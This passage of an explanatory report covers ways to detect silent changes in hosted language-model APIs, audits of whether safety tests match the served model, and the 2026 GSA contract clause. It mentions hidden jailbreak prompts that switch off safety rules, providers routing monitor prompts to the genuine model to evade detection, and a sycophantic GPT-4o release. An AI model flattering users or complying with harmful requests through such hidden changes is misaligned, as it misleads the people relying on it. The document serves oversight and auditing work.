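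In a test on altered copies of nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The closest alternative that also used only text, a version of Model Equality Testing run at a temperature of zero, reached 0.88 at a cost of $67 a year. The claim that B3IT costs one-thirtieth as much comes from this comparison. B3IT still costs about 16 times as much as log probability tracking.

With only three answers, a prompt that is still an even tie will give three matching answers one time in four, as though the tie had broken. Using five prompts reduces this problem, and in their field trial Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues counted only shifts that lasted at least four days. They checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight, or about 2.4 changes per endpoint per year. This is weak evidence that changes have become more common, because eight is a small number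 and the trial used different endpoints and a different alarm rule from the larger study.

One of the eight has a confirmed cause. On January 29, 2026, the provider Together AI redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, a different model twice the size. Chauvin notes in *Cheaply detecting changes in LLM APIs* that Together AI had announced this in its public changelog, so it was not a silent update. But a customer who hadn't read the changelog would have kept requesting the old model and received answers from the new one.

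B3IT does not work on every endpoint. A search of 131 endpoints, using up to 2,000 prompts on each, found border inputs on 76% of them. A more expensive search on reasoning models raised this to 78%. A change can also break the ties the monitor depends on, and the team may then have to look for new ones.

### Comparing whole answers

Model Equality Testing, which Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) introduced, takes a broader sample of what a model writes. The tester collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the endpoint and the same number from a reference, which can be the original model or the endpoint itself at an earlier date. The test counts the positions at which pairs of answers have the same character. If both sets come from the same model, two answers from different sets should match about as well as two from the same set:

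distance = matches within set A + matches within set B − 2 × matches between A and B

If two answers from the same set match in 12 places on average, but two answers from different sets match in only 9, the distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the sets did not differ, the distance would be close to zero. A permutation test then checks whether chance could explain the result.

When Gao and colleagues altered models themselves, by reducing their numerical precision or adding a hidden watermark to their text, the test typically detected the change 77% of the time. Its AUC was only 0.670 in the later comparison, but that benchmark included many much smaller changes.

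In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints serving Meta's Llama models, for less than $1 per check. Eleven produced answers that differed from those of Meta's published weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed every test, and its version of one Llama model was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints all passed. Gao and colleagues disclose that Liang, a co-author, co-founded Together AI, and they say the company did not see the results before publication.

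A large distance does not always mean worse answers. On a set of programming problems, distance explained only about 39% of the variation in how much accuracy differed between endpoints. Some pairs were far apart because both endpoints gave wrong answers, but of different kinds.

*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) turns the same idea into a continuous service called Stability Monitor. Every few hours, it sends an endpoint 800 short requests and converts the answers into lists of numbers that represent their content. It compares these with a baseline and accumulates evidence over repeated checks, much as the insurer's bets did. After an alarm, the newest results become the baseline.

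In controlled trials, Stability Monitor detected a switch to a different model, a new version, new serving software or lower precision at the next check. It took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6. In November 2025 the service watched several providers of the open model Kimi K2. The endpoint run by Moonshot, which created the model, never set off an alarm, while DeepInfra's set one off at almost every check. DeepInfra may have been spreading requests over different kinds of hardware, which Leshin and colleagues mention as a general cause of instability. Alarms that frequent would be of little use to a security team, except as a good reason not to assume that last week's test result still applied to that endpoint.

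### Checking that a model is the one advertised

A team that starts monitoring today can detect only later changes. If the provider was already serving a cheaper version of the model, the team will measure its baseline from that version. To discover this, the team needs the genuine model for comparison.

Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, compare an endpoint with a genuine copy of the model that they run themselves. They send each of 100 ordinary user prompts to the endpoint once and to their copy 100 times. They then use the genuine model to score how unlikely each answer's words are, and rank the endpoint's answer among the copy's 100 answers to the same prompt. If the endpoint serves the same model, its answer is equally likely to land at any rank. If its answers tend to cluster, for instance among the least likely, the endpoint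 is serving something else.

The test is good at detecting hidden system prompts that switch off a model's safety rules. Zhu and colleagues varied the share of altered answers from 0% to 100% and averaged the detection rate over that range. The average was between 86% and 90% for hidden jailbreak prompts, between 39% and 64% for models stored at 4-bit precision, and 13% or less for models stored at 8-bit precision. These averages are not comparable with the AUC figures in the earlier table, which are a different measure. The test needs the model's weights, so customers of closed models such as GPT-6 or Claude cannot use it.

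Many of those customers buy access through a reseller, and can compare the reseller's answers with the vendor's own. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, October 2026) describes a way to do this with five simple multiple-choice prompts, such as picking a letter, number or color. When asked to choose at random, models consistently pick some answers more often than others. The tester asks the vendor's endpoint each question 1,000 times and stores the totals, then asks the reseller each question 50 times. For each question, a chi-squared test checks whether the two sets of counts could come from the same source, and a formula combines the five results.

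Miao and colleagues tried every possible substitution among 16 models, including recent ones from Anthropic and OpenAI. For the four claimed models they examined most closely, the test was correct more than 99.5% of the time, and each check cost between 0.3 and 4.8 cents. They can also estimate what share of requests a reseller diverts to a cheaper model, though they tested this only in simulations.

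In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) used similar one-word questions on 165 models for less than $35 in total. With the threshold set so that false alarms and missed substitutions were equally common, each happened 7.3% of the time. Bruckner also compared 34 pairs of providers that claimed to serve the same model, and in 10 pairs the answers differed as much as answers from separate models. These checks are cheap enough to repeat, but a 7% false-alarm rate is too high to justify accusing a provider of fraud based on one result.

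| Method | What it needs | Cost or number of requests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability tracking | Log probabilities from the endpoint | $0.14 a year, hourly | Most endpoints don't return them |
| B3IT | Text, and prompts with tied answers | $2.20 a year, hourly | About a quarter of endpoints have no such prompts that are cheap to find |
| Model Equality Testing | Text, and a reference or older answers | Under $1 per check | Misses very small changes |
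| Stability Monitor | Text, and older answers | 800 short requests per check | Slow to notice small changes in settings |
| Rank-based test | Text, and a local copy of the model | 100 requests per check | Open models only; misses 8-bit precision |
| Reseller test | Text, and access to the vendor's own endpoint | 250 requests per check | Changed settings can look like a changed model |

Log probability tracking is the best way to monitor a hosted model over time when the vendor returns log probabilities, and B3IT is the best substitute when it doesn't. The last two methods are more useful when a company is choosing a provider or has suspicions about one.

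### What an alarm leaves open

An alarm is evidence that the endpoint's answers have changed, but the cause may be harmless. In December 2025 Stability Monitor reported a change at the provider Parasail, and Parasail confirmed that it had switched hardware suppliers after a machine failed. Zhu and colleagues found that Model Equality Testing flagged one endpoint every time because its answers lacked a leading space. Restoring the space largely removed the difference. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) notes that queries from outside cannot establish which explanation is true.

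The reseller test has the same problem with settings. Miao and colleagues kept the model the same and changed only its system prompt, temperature or other settings. Moderate changes, such as an instruction to answer in lowercase, made DeepSeek Flash fail nearly every check. After some larger changes, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed all 100 checks. The number of failed checks is therefore a poor guide to the size of the change.

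Monitors can also miss changes that are important to security. A prompt-injection filter should not react to the letter "x," so a vendor could switch the filter off without changing the log probabilities. The monitor would also miss a new rule that sends requests about hacking to an older model. Hourly sampling probably would not have revealed Anthropic's routing fault of August 2025 in its early weeks. The fault sent 0.8% of requests to the wrong servers, so a monitor sending one request an hour would have encountered it about once every five days, and one odd reading barely changes an average of 24.

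Some providers might try to avoid detection. A provider that recognized the monitor's prompts could send them to the genuine model and everything else to a cheaper one. Zhu and colleagues use ordinary user prompts partly for this reason. Bruckner suggests rewording the questions for each check, and argues that a provider able to imitate a model's answers to any such question would in effect be running the model. A provider could also send only some requests to the cheaper model, which *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) identifies as a way to weaken statistical tests.

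Deliberate evasion is a more realistic worry with an unknown reseller than with a large vendor, because a reseller can save money by substituting a cheaper model, while most of the vendor changes described so far were mistakes or attempts at improvement. Vendors can still obstruct monitoring unintentionally. On September 24, 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. At the prices in the study, this would raise the cost of log probability tracking from 14 cents to only about $1.70 a year.

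The hardest question after an alarm is whether the system has become less secure. *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary* (2026) measured how often models carried out an attack, and found large shifts in both directions while the model names stayed the same. Between the two halves of one round of testing, the rate rose from 27.4% to 81.0% for GPT-4o-mini and fell from 38.9% to 4.5% for GPT-4.1-mini. It's unclear from these figures whether OpenAI had changed anything, but given shifts like these, a team can't assume that a change is for the worse or that last month's result is still roughly accurate.

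An old result can also remain partly right. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) had language models decide how much to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. When one model was retested a year later under the same identifier, its pattern of bias had changed significantly. It still favored founders from elite universities, but the advantage had shrunk to about four-fifths of its original size. A change monitor could have flagged the first audit as out of date, but finding out how much of it still held required repeating it.

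A security team can use a cheap change monitor to decide when to rerun its own attack tests, where the vendor's terms allow such tests. The monitor shortens the time between a change and the next test and saves the team from repeating expensive tests every day, but it can't replace regular tests of the filters.

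## The Silent Updates Scorecard: can a safety test be tied to the model served?

A company choosing a hosted model can read the vendor's safety tests before running its own, but the results help only if the vendor still serves the system it tested. In a criminal case, police keep a chain of custody to show that an item in court is the one they found at the scene. For a hosted model, a chain of custody is a checkable link from a published safety test to the exact system the vendor now serves.

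In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) looked for this link at nine AI developers and did not find a complete one at any. They also examined seven companies that host models.

### What the audit found

Abraham and Bucknall assessed nine developers: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. They asked 29 questions about each one's version names, changelogs, chatbots, retirement of old models, safety tests, repeatable outputs and openness to outside monitoring. They used only evidence that any outsider could get, such as documentation, terms of service, ordinary API responses and archived web pages.

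One person scored all nine developers. The second author then checked whether the evidence supported each score, but did not score the developers separately. When all nine scored zero on a question, the two searched for counterexamples, so the zeros are more reliable than the ranking, where a point or two could depend on one person's reading of the evidence.

| What an outsider can find | Developers (of 9) |
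|---|---|
| Versioned or dated model names | 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 |
| Documentation of a fixed snapshot that customers can request | 5 |
| A list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| A safety report that identifies the exact snapshot tested | 1 |
| A way to confirm that the served system is the tested one | 0 |

The average score was 16.4 out of 37, with OpenAI highest at 23 and Meta lowest at 8. A low score means a developer has published little, not that it has behaved badly. Meta's API was also partly closed to outsiders during the audit.

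Eight developers keep public release notes, mostly about new models and prices. Abraham and Bucknall write that "only four of nine" also document changes in how existing versions behave, but the score code in the same sentence gives three of nine. By either count, most developers don't document these changes. Only two flag changes that affect safety, the changes a security team would most want to know about.

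Anthropic is the only developer that identifies the snapshot it tested. It states in the Opus 4.7 system card that it ran its evaluations on the final released version. Abraham and Bucknall call this a partial pass because Anthropic reports some dangerous-capability results as the highest score among several internal versions, including some without safeguards. This is a cautious way to report results, but those scores don't describe the product that customers use.

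In *Model IDs and versioning*, Anthropic also promises not to change the weights or configuration behind a model ID. It makes no such promise about the request router, the safety classifiers or the sampling logic. Two of the August 2025 faults were in routing and sampling.

### One name, ten releases

The name deepseek-chat shows how quickly a test result can expire. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) records ten releases under that name between May 2024 and December 2025:

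| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat | Days since the previous release |
|---|---|---|
| May 17, 2024 | V2-0517 | – |
| June 28, 2024 | V2-0628 | 42 |
| September 5, 2024 | V2.5 | 69 |
| December 10, 2024 | V2.5-1210 | 96 |
| December 26, 2024 | V3 | 16 |
| March 24, 2025 | V3-0324 | 88 |
| August 21, 2025 | V3.1 | 150 |
| September 22, 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | 32 |
| September 29, 2025 | V3.2-Exp | 7 |
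| December 1, 2025 | V3.2 | 63 |

If a company tested its DeepSeek-based assistant on September 22, 2025, the result stayed current for one week. The company's own code could have stayed the same during the nineteen months in which DeepSeek replaced the model nine times.

DeepSeek gave each version a name and a date, so these updates were not silent. A customer who read the log knew when to retest but learned little about what to test for. None of the ten entries includes a refusal rate or an attack success rate. The first entry reports that the model's score on an instruction-following test rose from 63.9% to 77.6%. DeepSeek presents this as an improvement, but a security team would want to know whether the model had also become more willing to follow an attacker's instructions.

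In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed the name deepseek-chat at V4-Flash and announced that it would retire the name in July. It has also changed the models behind its newer names. On July 31 it retrained the model behind deepseek-v4-flash, and in September it retired that model and routed requests for that name to V4.1 Flash.

### GPT-5's system card

OpenAI published a forty-page system card for GPT-5 with safety scores by category, but didn't state which snapshot it tested. It gives the scores for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main," which are names for product lines. An auditor whose company uses gpt-5-2025-08-07, a dated snapshot, therefore can't tell from the card whether the scores apply to that model.

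The date in the snapshot's name is the day OpenAI launched GPT-5, so the auditor could reasonably guess that the snapshot matches one of the tested models, but she could not confirm it. Even if she were right, she wouldn't know whether the filters and system prompt were the same as in the test.

OpenAI's older API also returns a "system fingerprint" with each answer, a code that OpenAI describes as identifying the configuration behind the answer. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) analyzed 69,600 of these codes from six OpenAI model names over two months, with the same prompt and settings throughout. The steadiest name, a snapshot from May 2024, returned 37 different codes, and gpt-4.1 returned 223. No code accounted for more than 19% of any name's answers.

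The fingerprint therefore can't show that a system is the one OpenAI tested. The codes also don't show that the models' behavior kept changing, because OpenAI doesn't document exactly what they mean and many may only distinguish one group of machines from another. The 2025 log-probability study found no large changes on any of its 19 OpenAI endpoints. OpenAI has since deprecated the fingerprint and left it out of its newer interface.

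### The same model from another host

The link between a safety test and the model served is weaker still when a customer gets the model from a company other than its developer. Azure applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API doesn't have, so an attack success rate measured on one may not hold on the other. Together AI discloses that it serves the open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, while Groq doesn't disclose the precision it uses for the same model. Ferrara argues in *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship* (2026) that precision matters for safety because developers test models at full precision and people rarely recheck the compressed versions.

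Abraham and Bucknall's scores are little help to a buyer choosing a host, because six of the seven hosts met three of the four criteria and Fireworks AI met two. Only Together AI disclosed the precision of its models.

*The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a separate audit presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, covered seven developers and six hosts. It too found no provider whose public documentation completed the chain of custody. It added a requirement that providers explain when a change in behavior leads them to repeat a safety evaluation or narrow an earlier claim.

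The ICML audit also included four small tests of live systems. Behavior varied between endpoints serving DeepSeek V3, between languages on a single deployment, and over 30 days of repeated prompts. Some answers steered away from a harmful request without refusing it, which a count of refusals would miss. The causes remain unknown because the providers had not publicly tied the systems to specific tested versions.

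The two audits agree, but both rely on public documentation, so they would miss a link between a safety test and the model served if the vendor shows it only to a large customer or a government tester. Many products may have no published test to link to. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that the developers of 25 of 30 AI agents disclosed no internal safety results.

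### Could vendors prove which system they serve?

Replicate, one of the seven hosts, already identifies versions of many models by a content hash, a short code computed from the files. Changing the files changes the hash. A tester can record the hash on the day of the test, request the same version a year later and get identical files, as long as Replicate runs the version it says it runs.

This doesn't cover everything that Replicate hosts. Replicate's *Official models* describes more than 100 models, including closed ones such as Google's Veo 3, that the company keeps up to date and that customers call without specifying a version. Replicate's *Run all models with the same API endpoint* (2025) explains that one address accepts model names with or without a version, so customers have to check which kind their programs use.

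A vendor could publish the hash of a closed model without revealing the weights, but customers would have no way to check that their answers came from the matching file. Ristea and Mavroudis describe how special hardware could provide that check:

1. The vendor runs the model in a sealed area of the processor, known as a trusted execution environment.
2. The hardware produces a signed report that identifies the weights and settings loaded there.
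3. The system signs each answer with a key tied to that report.
4. The customer compares the report with the one from the safety test.

The reports no longer match if the vendor changes anything they cover, and the customer never sees the weights. But the vendor has to cooperate and pay for hardware, engineering and key management that do not yet exist for AI systems at commercial scale. The method also fails if the vendor controls the whole system that produces the reports.

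The report must cover more than the model's weights. For *The name is not the model*, an independent tester sent the same 100 harmful requests to Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview through OpenRouter and directly through Google. A panel of 11 AI graders found that the model complied with 57% of the requests through OpenRouter and 12% through Google. A simpler count of compliance fell from 57% to 19% in twelve days under one dated version name on OpenRouter.

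With 100 requests, chance would almost never produce a drop that large. The experiment covered only one model name and one router, so it doesn't show how common such gaps are. The tester could not tell what differed behind the model name, but a hidden prompt or policy seemed more likely than different weights. If so, a matching weight hash would have given customers false confidence.

### Whether outsiders may test

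Without proof from the vendor, outsiders can repeat the safety tests on the system now served, but the vendor's terms may restrict this. Abraham and Bucknall count six of the nine developers as restricting benchmarking. Only Cohere does so explicitly, forbidding use of its service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes." OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader clauses against competing products, which Abraham and Bucknall think could plausibly extend to benchmarking.

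They point out that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude in July 2025 and that news reports listed benchmarking among the concerns. The example is weaker than it appears, because the clause quoted in TechRepublic's *Claude API Controversy* covers building competing products, training competing models and reverse engineering. Anthropic also said it would keep access open "for the purposes of benchmarking and safety evaluations," according to The Decoder's *Anthropic blocks OpenAI from accessing Claude models over alleged contract breach*.

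A company testing its own email assistant is not building a rival model, so the broader clauses probably pose little risk to it. The company would still be wise to get written permission before running attack tests, because a vendor could mistake them for real attacks.

Abraham and Bucknall propose a legal safe harbor for good-faith testing. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, notify the vendor within a set time and have no commercial purpose. With the last condition, the safe harbor would protect university researchers but could exclude security companies, which do much of the skilled testing, and perhaps businesses checking products they have bought.

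### Three triggers for disclosure

AI rules often require action after a "material" or "substantial" change without defining either word clearly. Abraham and Bucknall propose three triggers instead:

| Trigger | What sets it off | What the vendor must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | A large shift in benchmark scores or refusals, or a new dangerous capability | Repeat the full safety evaluation |
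| Drift | Answers to a large set of fixed prompts move beyond a threshold | Update the documentation |
| Component | A change to the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools, computing budget or tokenizer | Log and disclose the change within a set time |

The component trigger would have covered several of the changes described earlier, including Claude Code's lower effort setting and its limit on answer length. It would also have covered the load-balancing change of August 29, 2025. A log entry for that change would have given customers a date to compare with the timing of their own problems. The list should also include the software that chooses tokens, where another of that month's faults occurred.

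The drift trigger depends on the choice of prompts. It would have caught the sycophantic version of GPT-4o only if some of the prompts invited flattery.

Thresholds are difficult to set, and Abraham and Bucknall leave the numbers to negotiation. Suppose a vendor must repeat its evaluation whenever the refusal rate on 500 harmful prompts moves by two percentage points. If the model has a 95% chance of refusing each prompt, the difference between two runs has a standard error of

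√[2 × 0.95 × 0.05 ÷ 500] ≈ 1.4 percentage points

An unchanged model would then set off the trigger about one time in six. (The runs would vary less if the model always refused some prompts and never refused others.) A higher threshold would cause fewer false alarms but miss more real changes.

Small changes can also add up. Ten updates that each lower the refusal rate by 1.5 points would take it from 95% to 80% without setting off the trigger. The vendor should therefore compare each update with the last version it fully evaluated, not just the previous version.

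An update can also raise the average score while bringing back old failures. *SURE* (Han, Jung and Lee) proposes comparing two versions prompt by prompt on a frozen set of tests. If an update fixes 20 failures in a set of 500 tests but brings back 10 others, the score rises by two points even though 10 attacks that had been blocked work again.

Vendors may tune their models to the test prompts, so that the scores stay steady while other behavior changes. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the prompts or letting qualified outsiders keep some private. Ristea and Mavroudis would use both public and private prompts. If answers to the public prompts stay the same while answers to the private ones shift, the vendor may have tuned the model to the public set.

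Test prompts are hard to keep private because sending one to a vendor's API reveals it to the vendor. Some evaluators have started to address this. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes reserve prompts that the industry group MLCommons can rotate into its safety benchmark, and a method from Google DeepMind that prevents Google from seeing an evaluator's prompts.

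### Arguments for and against disclosing each change

The component trigger has no minimum size, so a vendor would have to report even a minor change to a filter. A company with five vendors that each adjusted a filter daily would receive about 1,800 notices a year. *Update Opacity* (Ferrario and Hatherley, 2026) argues that reporting everything overloads users, while reporting nothing leaves them relying on a system they no longer understand. It proposes notifying each group of users only about the changes that matter to its work, since a doctor treating an emergency, for example, has no time to read update notes.

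Security teams can handle more notices than doctors can because software can read most of them. A vendor could publish a feed with an entry such as "prompt-injection filter, version 212, 14:00," and the customer's system could then run a short set of attack tests. Only two of the nine developers have a machine-readable changelog.

An entry like that would also partly address vendors' concern about telling attackers how their safeguards work, because a version number and a time reveal very little. Anthropic gave a similar reason for hiding its limits on AI development work in Fable 5. Secrecy also offers limited protection. *A Security-Oriented Lifecycle Model for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) notes that attackers can work out a filter's rules by probing it.

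The argument for secrecy is stronger when a safeguard is broken or a repair is incomplete, because announcing immediately that a filter had failed would invite attacks. A rule could allow a delay like Microsoft's with EchoLeak but require the vendor to publish the dates afterward, so customers could tell which of their tests had expired and which logs to search.

Vendors also object to the cost. Abraham and Bucknall expect resistance because fixed thresholds would mean more compliance work, more exposure to audits and less freedom to change products. In *AI Model Facts*, written for the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Perault argues that many disclosure mandates do little for users and burden startups that compete with larger companies. The firm invests in such startups, and Perault mainly discusses disclosures about training data, model design and predicted harms. A log of changes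 should cost much less, since a well-run vendor already needs one to investigate its own faults. Repeating a full safety evaluation is expensive, so a small developer could reasonably ask for a higher threshold before it has to repeat one.

Abraham and Bucknall answer that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. The comparison is imperfect because AI vendors may change a filter far more often than a manufacturer redesigns an aircraft part. Ferrario and Hatherley describe a closer precedent in the US regulator's approach to medical software that uses machine learning. The manufacturer specifies in advance the kinds of change it expects to make and how it will test them. An AI vendor could do the same for routine filter updates and issue individual notices only for changes outside the plan.

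## The US government's 2026 contract clause: notice, testing and fixed versions

A vendor that isn't legally required to disclose changes may still agree to do so in a contract, especially if the customer is large. In September 2026 the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for other US federal agencies, issued a standard clause for contracts that involve language models. The clause requires contractors to report some changes, let the agency try a replacement model before the old one is withdrawn, and allow the agency to run its own tests.

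The clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, took effect on October 19. GSA issued it as a class deviation, which lets an agency depart from its own buying rules before formal rulemaking. Will reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026) that the clause stays in force until GSA withdraws it or writes it into the regulations, and that contracting officers may add it to existing contracts.

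### What the contractor owes the agency

Zava (2026), in *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window*, recommends the clause as a model for private buyers and sets out its main deadlines:

| Event | What the contractor must do | Timing |
|---|---|---|
| The contractor plans to discontinue or replace a model | Use "reasonable efforts" to provide the successor and its documentation while the old model still runs | At least 30 calendar days for a major version and 15 for a minor one, before the switch |
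| A material change weakens the system | Describe the change, its purpose, how the contractor evaluated it and the harm found | Within 7 calendar days of identifying the change |
| Another company retires the model | Pass on the news, and make best efforts to provide the successor as soon as it is available | Within 5 business days of hearing from that company |

The first rule applies when one model replaces another. The second also covers changes under the same model name. It applies to a "material change that materially increases" bias in the outputs, reduces safety guardrails or behavioral constraints, or lowers the outputs' truthfulness or the system's performance. A vendor that loosened its prompt-injection filter could trigger the second rule without changing the model.

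Zava warns that "reasonable efforts" is not a guarantee. The 30- and 15-day periods for major and minor versions date from the first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), which defined neither kind of version. If the vendor's own numbering determines which period applies, a vendor could halve the evaluation period by giving a heavily retrained model a minor version number. DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-v4-flash when it retrained the model behind it in July 2026.

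The seven-day rule gives no advance warning, because the period starts when the contractor identifies the change. If a contractor changes a filter on the 1st of the month and discovers on the 20th that the new filter lets more attacks through, the contractor has until the 27th to tell the agency. By then, the agency may have relied on outdated test results for 26 days. OpenAI withdrew the sycophantic version of GPT-4o within five days of starting its release, so a notice sent within the deadline could have arrived after the withdrawal.

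A contractor that runs few tests will identify few changes for the worse. None of the vendors in the earlier cases published prompt-injection results for the faulty versions of their models, and if they had not run such tests, they would have had nothing to report. The rule works better for deliberate changes. Anthropic knew from its own tests that lower effort in Claude Code gave slightly worse results, and it designed the hidden filter in Fable 5 to weaken some answers. Under this clause, a federal customer could have argued that Anthropic owed it an explanation of both within a week, although the company might have replied that the effects were too small to be material.

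### The agency's own tests

Will quotes a provision that lets the government test the model automatically for safety, accuracy, bias and anything else it wants to measure. According to Zava, this right covers the system as deployed and configured for the agency's users, and the contractor must make best efforts to provide the testing tools. The agency can therefore test the model together with its filters, system prompt and routing. A test on a separate endpoint could miss a fault in any of these, and would have missed Anthropic's 2025 routing error.

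The right to test is valuable because many developers' terms may restrict benchmarking. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that the clause takes precedence over conflicting terms of service, including terms that users accept by clicking. The clause therefore overrides such restrictions when the agency buys directly from the developer. If the agency buys through another company, that company may have promised the developer not to benchmark the model, and the developer has not signed the agency's contract. The company should resolve any conflict between its two agreements before it bids.

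The clause also helps an agency identify which model answered. For AI agents, the contractor must provide, through a documented API, a summary of the intermediate steps the system recorded, including routing decisions and retrieved sources. An agency using a product like Fable 5.1 could use these summaries to count how often a filter passed requests to an older model. The contractor only has to summarize what the system records, so Zava advises buyers to retrieve one summary during a trial and check it for gaps.

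### What changed after industry objected

GSA published its first draft in March 2026 and a revised one in June, and more than 75 comments followed over the summer. Several terms then changed:

| Subject | Earlier draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|
| Products covered | June: excluded models embedded in a "common commercial product," such as a word processor | Expressly includes AI-enabled document and productivity tools, but excludes tools that contractors use only internally |
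| Seven-day notice | June: "any change" with the listed effects | A "material change" with those effects |
| Tools for the agency's tests | March: the contractor must provide them | The contractor must make best efforts to provide them |
| Suspending use | June: until the contractor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing a system after termination for cause | June: up to a percentage that the contracting officer would set | At most 25% of the affected order |
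| Political neutrality | June: no "partisan or ideological judgments" in the model | Reasonable efforts to make the model answer factual questions accurately and objectively |

Industry did not get every change it wanted. The revised clause gives the government a broader right to suspend use and covers more office software. It now appears to be meant for tools such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant involved in EchoLeak. The evaluation periods and the seven-day deadline remain from the first draft.

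The most serious objection came from companies that resell or build on someone else's model. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, whose members sell commercial products to the government, argued in its *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) that these contractors often learn of a model change only if the developer publishes release notes, and that they cannot make a large developer notify them. The Coalition asked GSA to require notice only of changes that the contractor knew about or could reasonably discover from the developer's disclosures.

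Contractors can detect many model changes without the developer's help. Log probability tracking costs very little where it works, and an integrator with hundreds of customers could run it once for all of them. Under the Coalition's wording, a contractor could ignore evidence of a change because the developer hadn't disclosed the change. It would be unfair to punish contractors for missing a change that nobody could have detected, but a better rule would hold them responsible for what they could learn from inexpensive monitoring as well as what the developer disclosed.

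The June draft also required 30 days' written notice before any planned material change, including the replacement of a model or its developer. Neither Will nor Zava mentions this rule in describing the final clause, so an agency should check its contract before relying on 30 days' warning. The five-day rule for models that another company retires, which was not in the March draft, answers part of the Coalition's complaint because the contractor has to pass on only the notice it receives.

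The Association for Competitive Technology (2026), which represents small and medium-sized software companies, objected to the June draft's definition of a material change, which included any modification that "could affect the trustworthiness, security, or operational integrity" of the contract. The Association pointed out that almost any software change could do that. People may update each of a modern service's many components several times a day, and automated tools adjust them even more often. A contractor that took the definition literally might have to collect and report hundreds of changes.

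The Association proposed a standard based on the risk of each change. This would reduce the number of notices, but someone would have to estimate the risk, and vendors have misjudged it before, as OpenAI did when it expected the effect of its GPT-4o update to be subtle. A contractor could instead keep a machine-readable log of every change and send written notices only for those it considers risky, much like the component trigger in Abraham and Bucknall's disclosure proposal. The agency could then look up a change that the contractor had wrongly thought harmless.

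Contractors also objected to the secrecy of the tests. Under the June draft, the government had to disclose its methods only if it used the results to terminate a contract. The Association accepted that secrecy stops companies from building a model to pass one particular test, but it worried that a contractor could lose its contract for failing a standard it had never seen. It suggested that agencies publish a general description of the tests when they sign the contract. This seems sensible for security tests. An agency could announce that it will measure how often planted instructions make the assistant send data outside, but keep the instructions private.

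### Contracts that treat drift as normal

Some vendors get legal advice to define drift in the contract as normal for AI, so that it doesn't count as a breach of warranty. This runs counter to GSA's clause. A software warranty usually promises that a product will perform substantially as its documentation describes, so a customer whose assistant got worse could otherwise argue that the vendor had broken this promise.

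The disclaimer is partly fair. A vendor can't promise that a model will give the same answer twice, and it doesn't control what its customers' customers write. If the insurer's leak rate rises because people have started sending claims in another language, the vendor isn't at fault. But a broad definition of drift would also excuse a vendor that replaced the model with a cheaper one under the same name. A buyer can accept the disclaimer for random variation and changes in the inputs, but insist that it not cover changes the vendor makes.

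Even with that wording, the buyer would need evidence. The contract could name a fixed set of test cases, require them to be run on the day of signing, and set how far the results may move before the buyer can leave without a penalty. The vendor might tune its model to those cases, so the buyer should keep some private. An independent tester could hold the private cases if the vendor doesn't trust the buyer to score them fairly.

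GSA's seven-day rule requires the contractor to report changes to a model but does not forbid changes that make it worse. Once a change is reported, the agency can test the system and suspend its use without first proving a breach. This is weaker protection than a warranty guaranteeing a level of performance, but vendors can accept it more easily.

### Rules on change in medicine and in the EU

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorize changes to AI-enabled medical devices in advance. A device's maker can include a "predetermined change control plan" in its application for approval, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test each one, and the expected benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. For example, a company might plan to retrain its skin cancer detection program using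 images from new cameras, provided that the program still detects at least 95% of the cancers in a fixed test set. If the company wanted the program to diagnose a different disease, it would normally have to apply again.

This approach suits a maker that controls its own model. A company that builds a device on a vendor's hosted model can't describe in advance changes the vendor hasn't told it about, so it would need a contract that keeps the model version fixed.

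Under the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system, such as one that screens job applicants, must repeat the conformity assessment (the check that the system meets the Act's requirements) after a "substantial modification." This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. Changes that the provider planned and documented at the start don't count, even if the system goes on learning after its release, which makes the rule similar to the FDA's. The high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU has moved to delay them until December 2027 for most stand-alone systems and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

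Neither rule would help most companies that use an email assistant, because it is not a medical device and would usually fall outside the high-risk category. The GSA clause covers such assistants, but only when the government is the customer. Other buyers have to negotiate similar terms and do the testing themselves.

### From notice to switch

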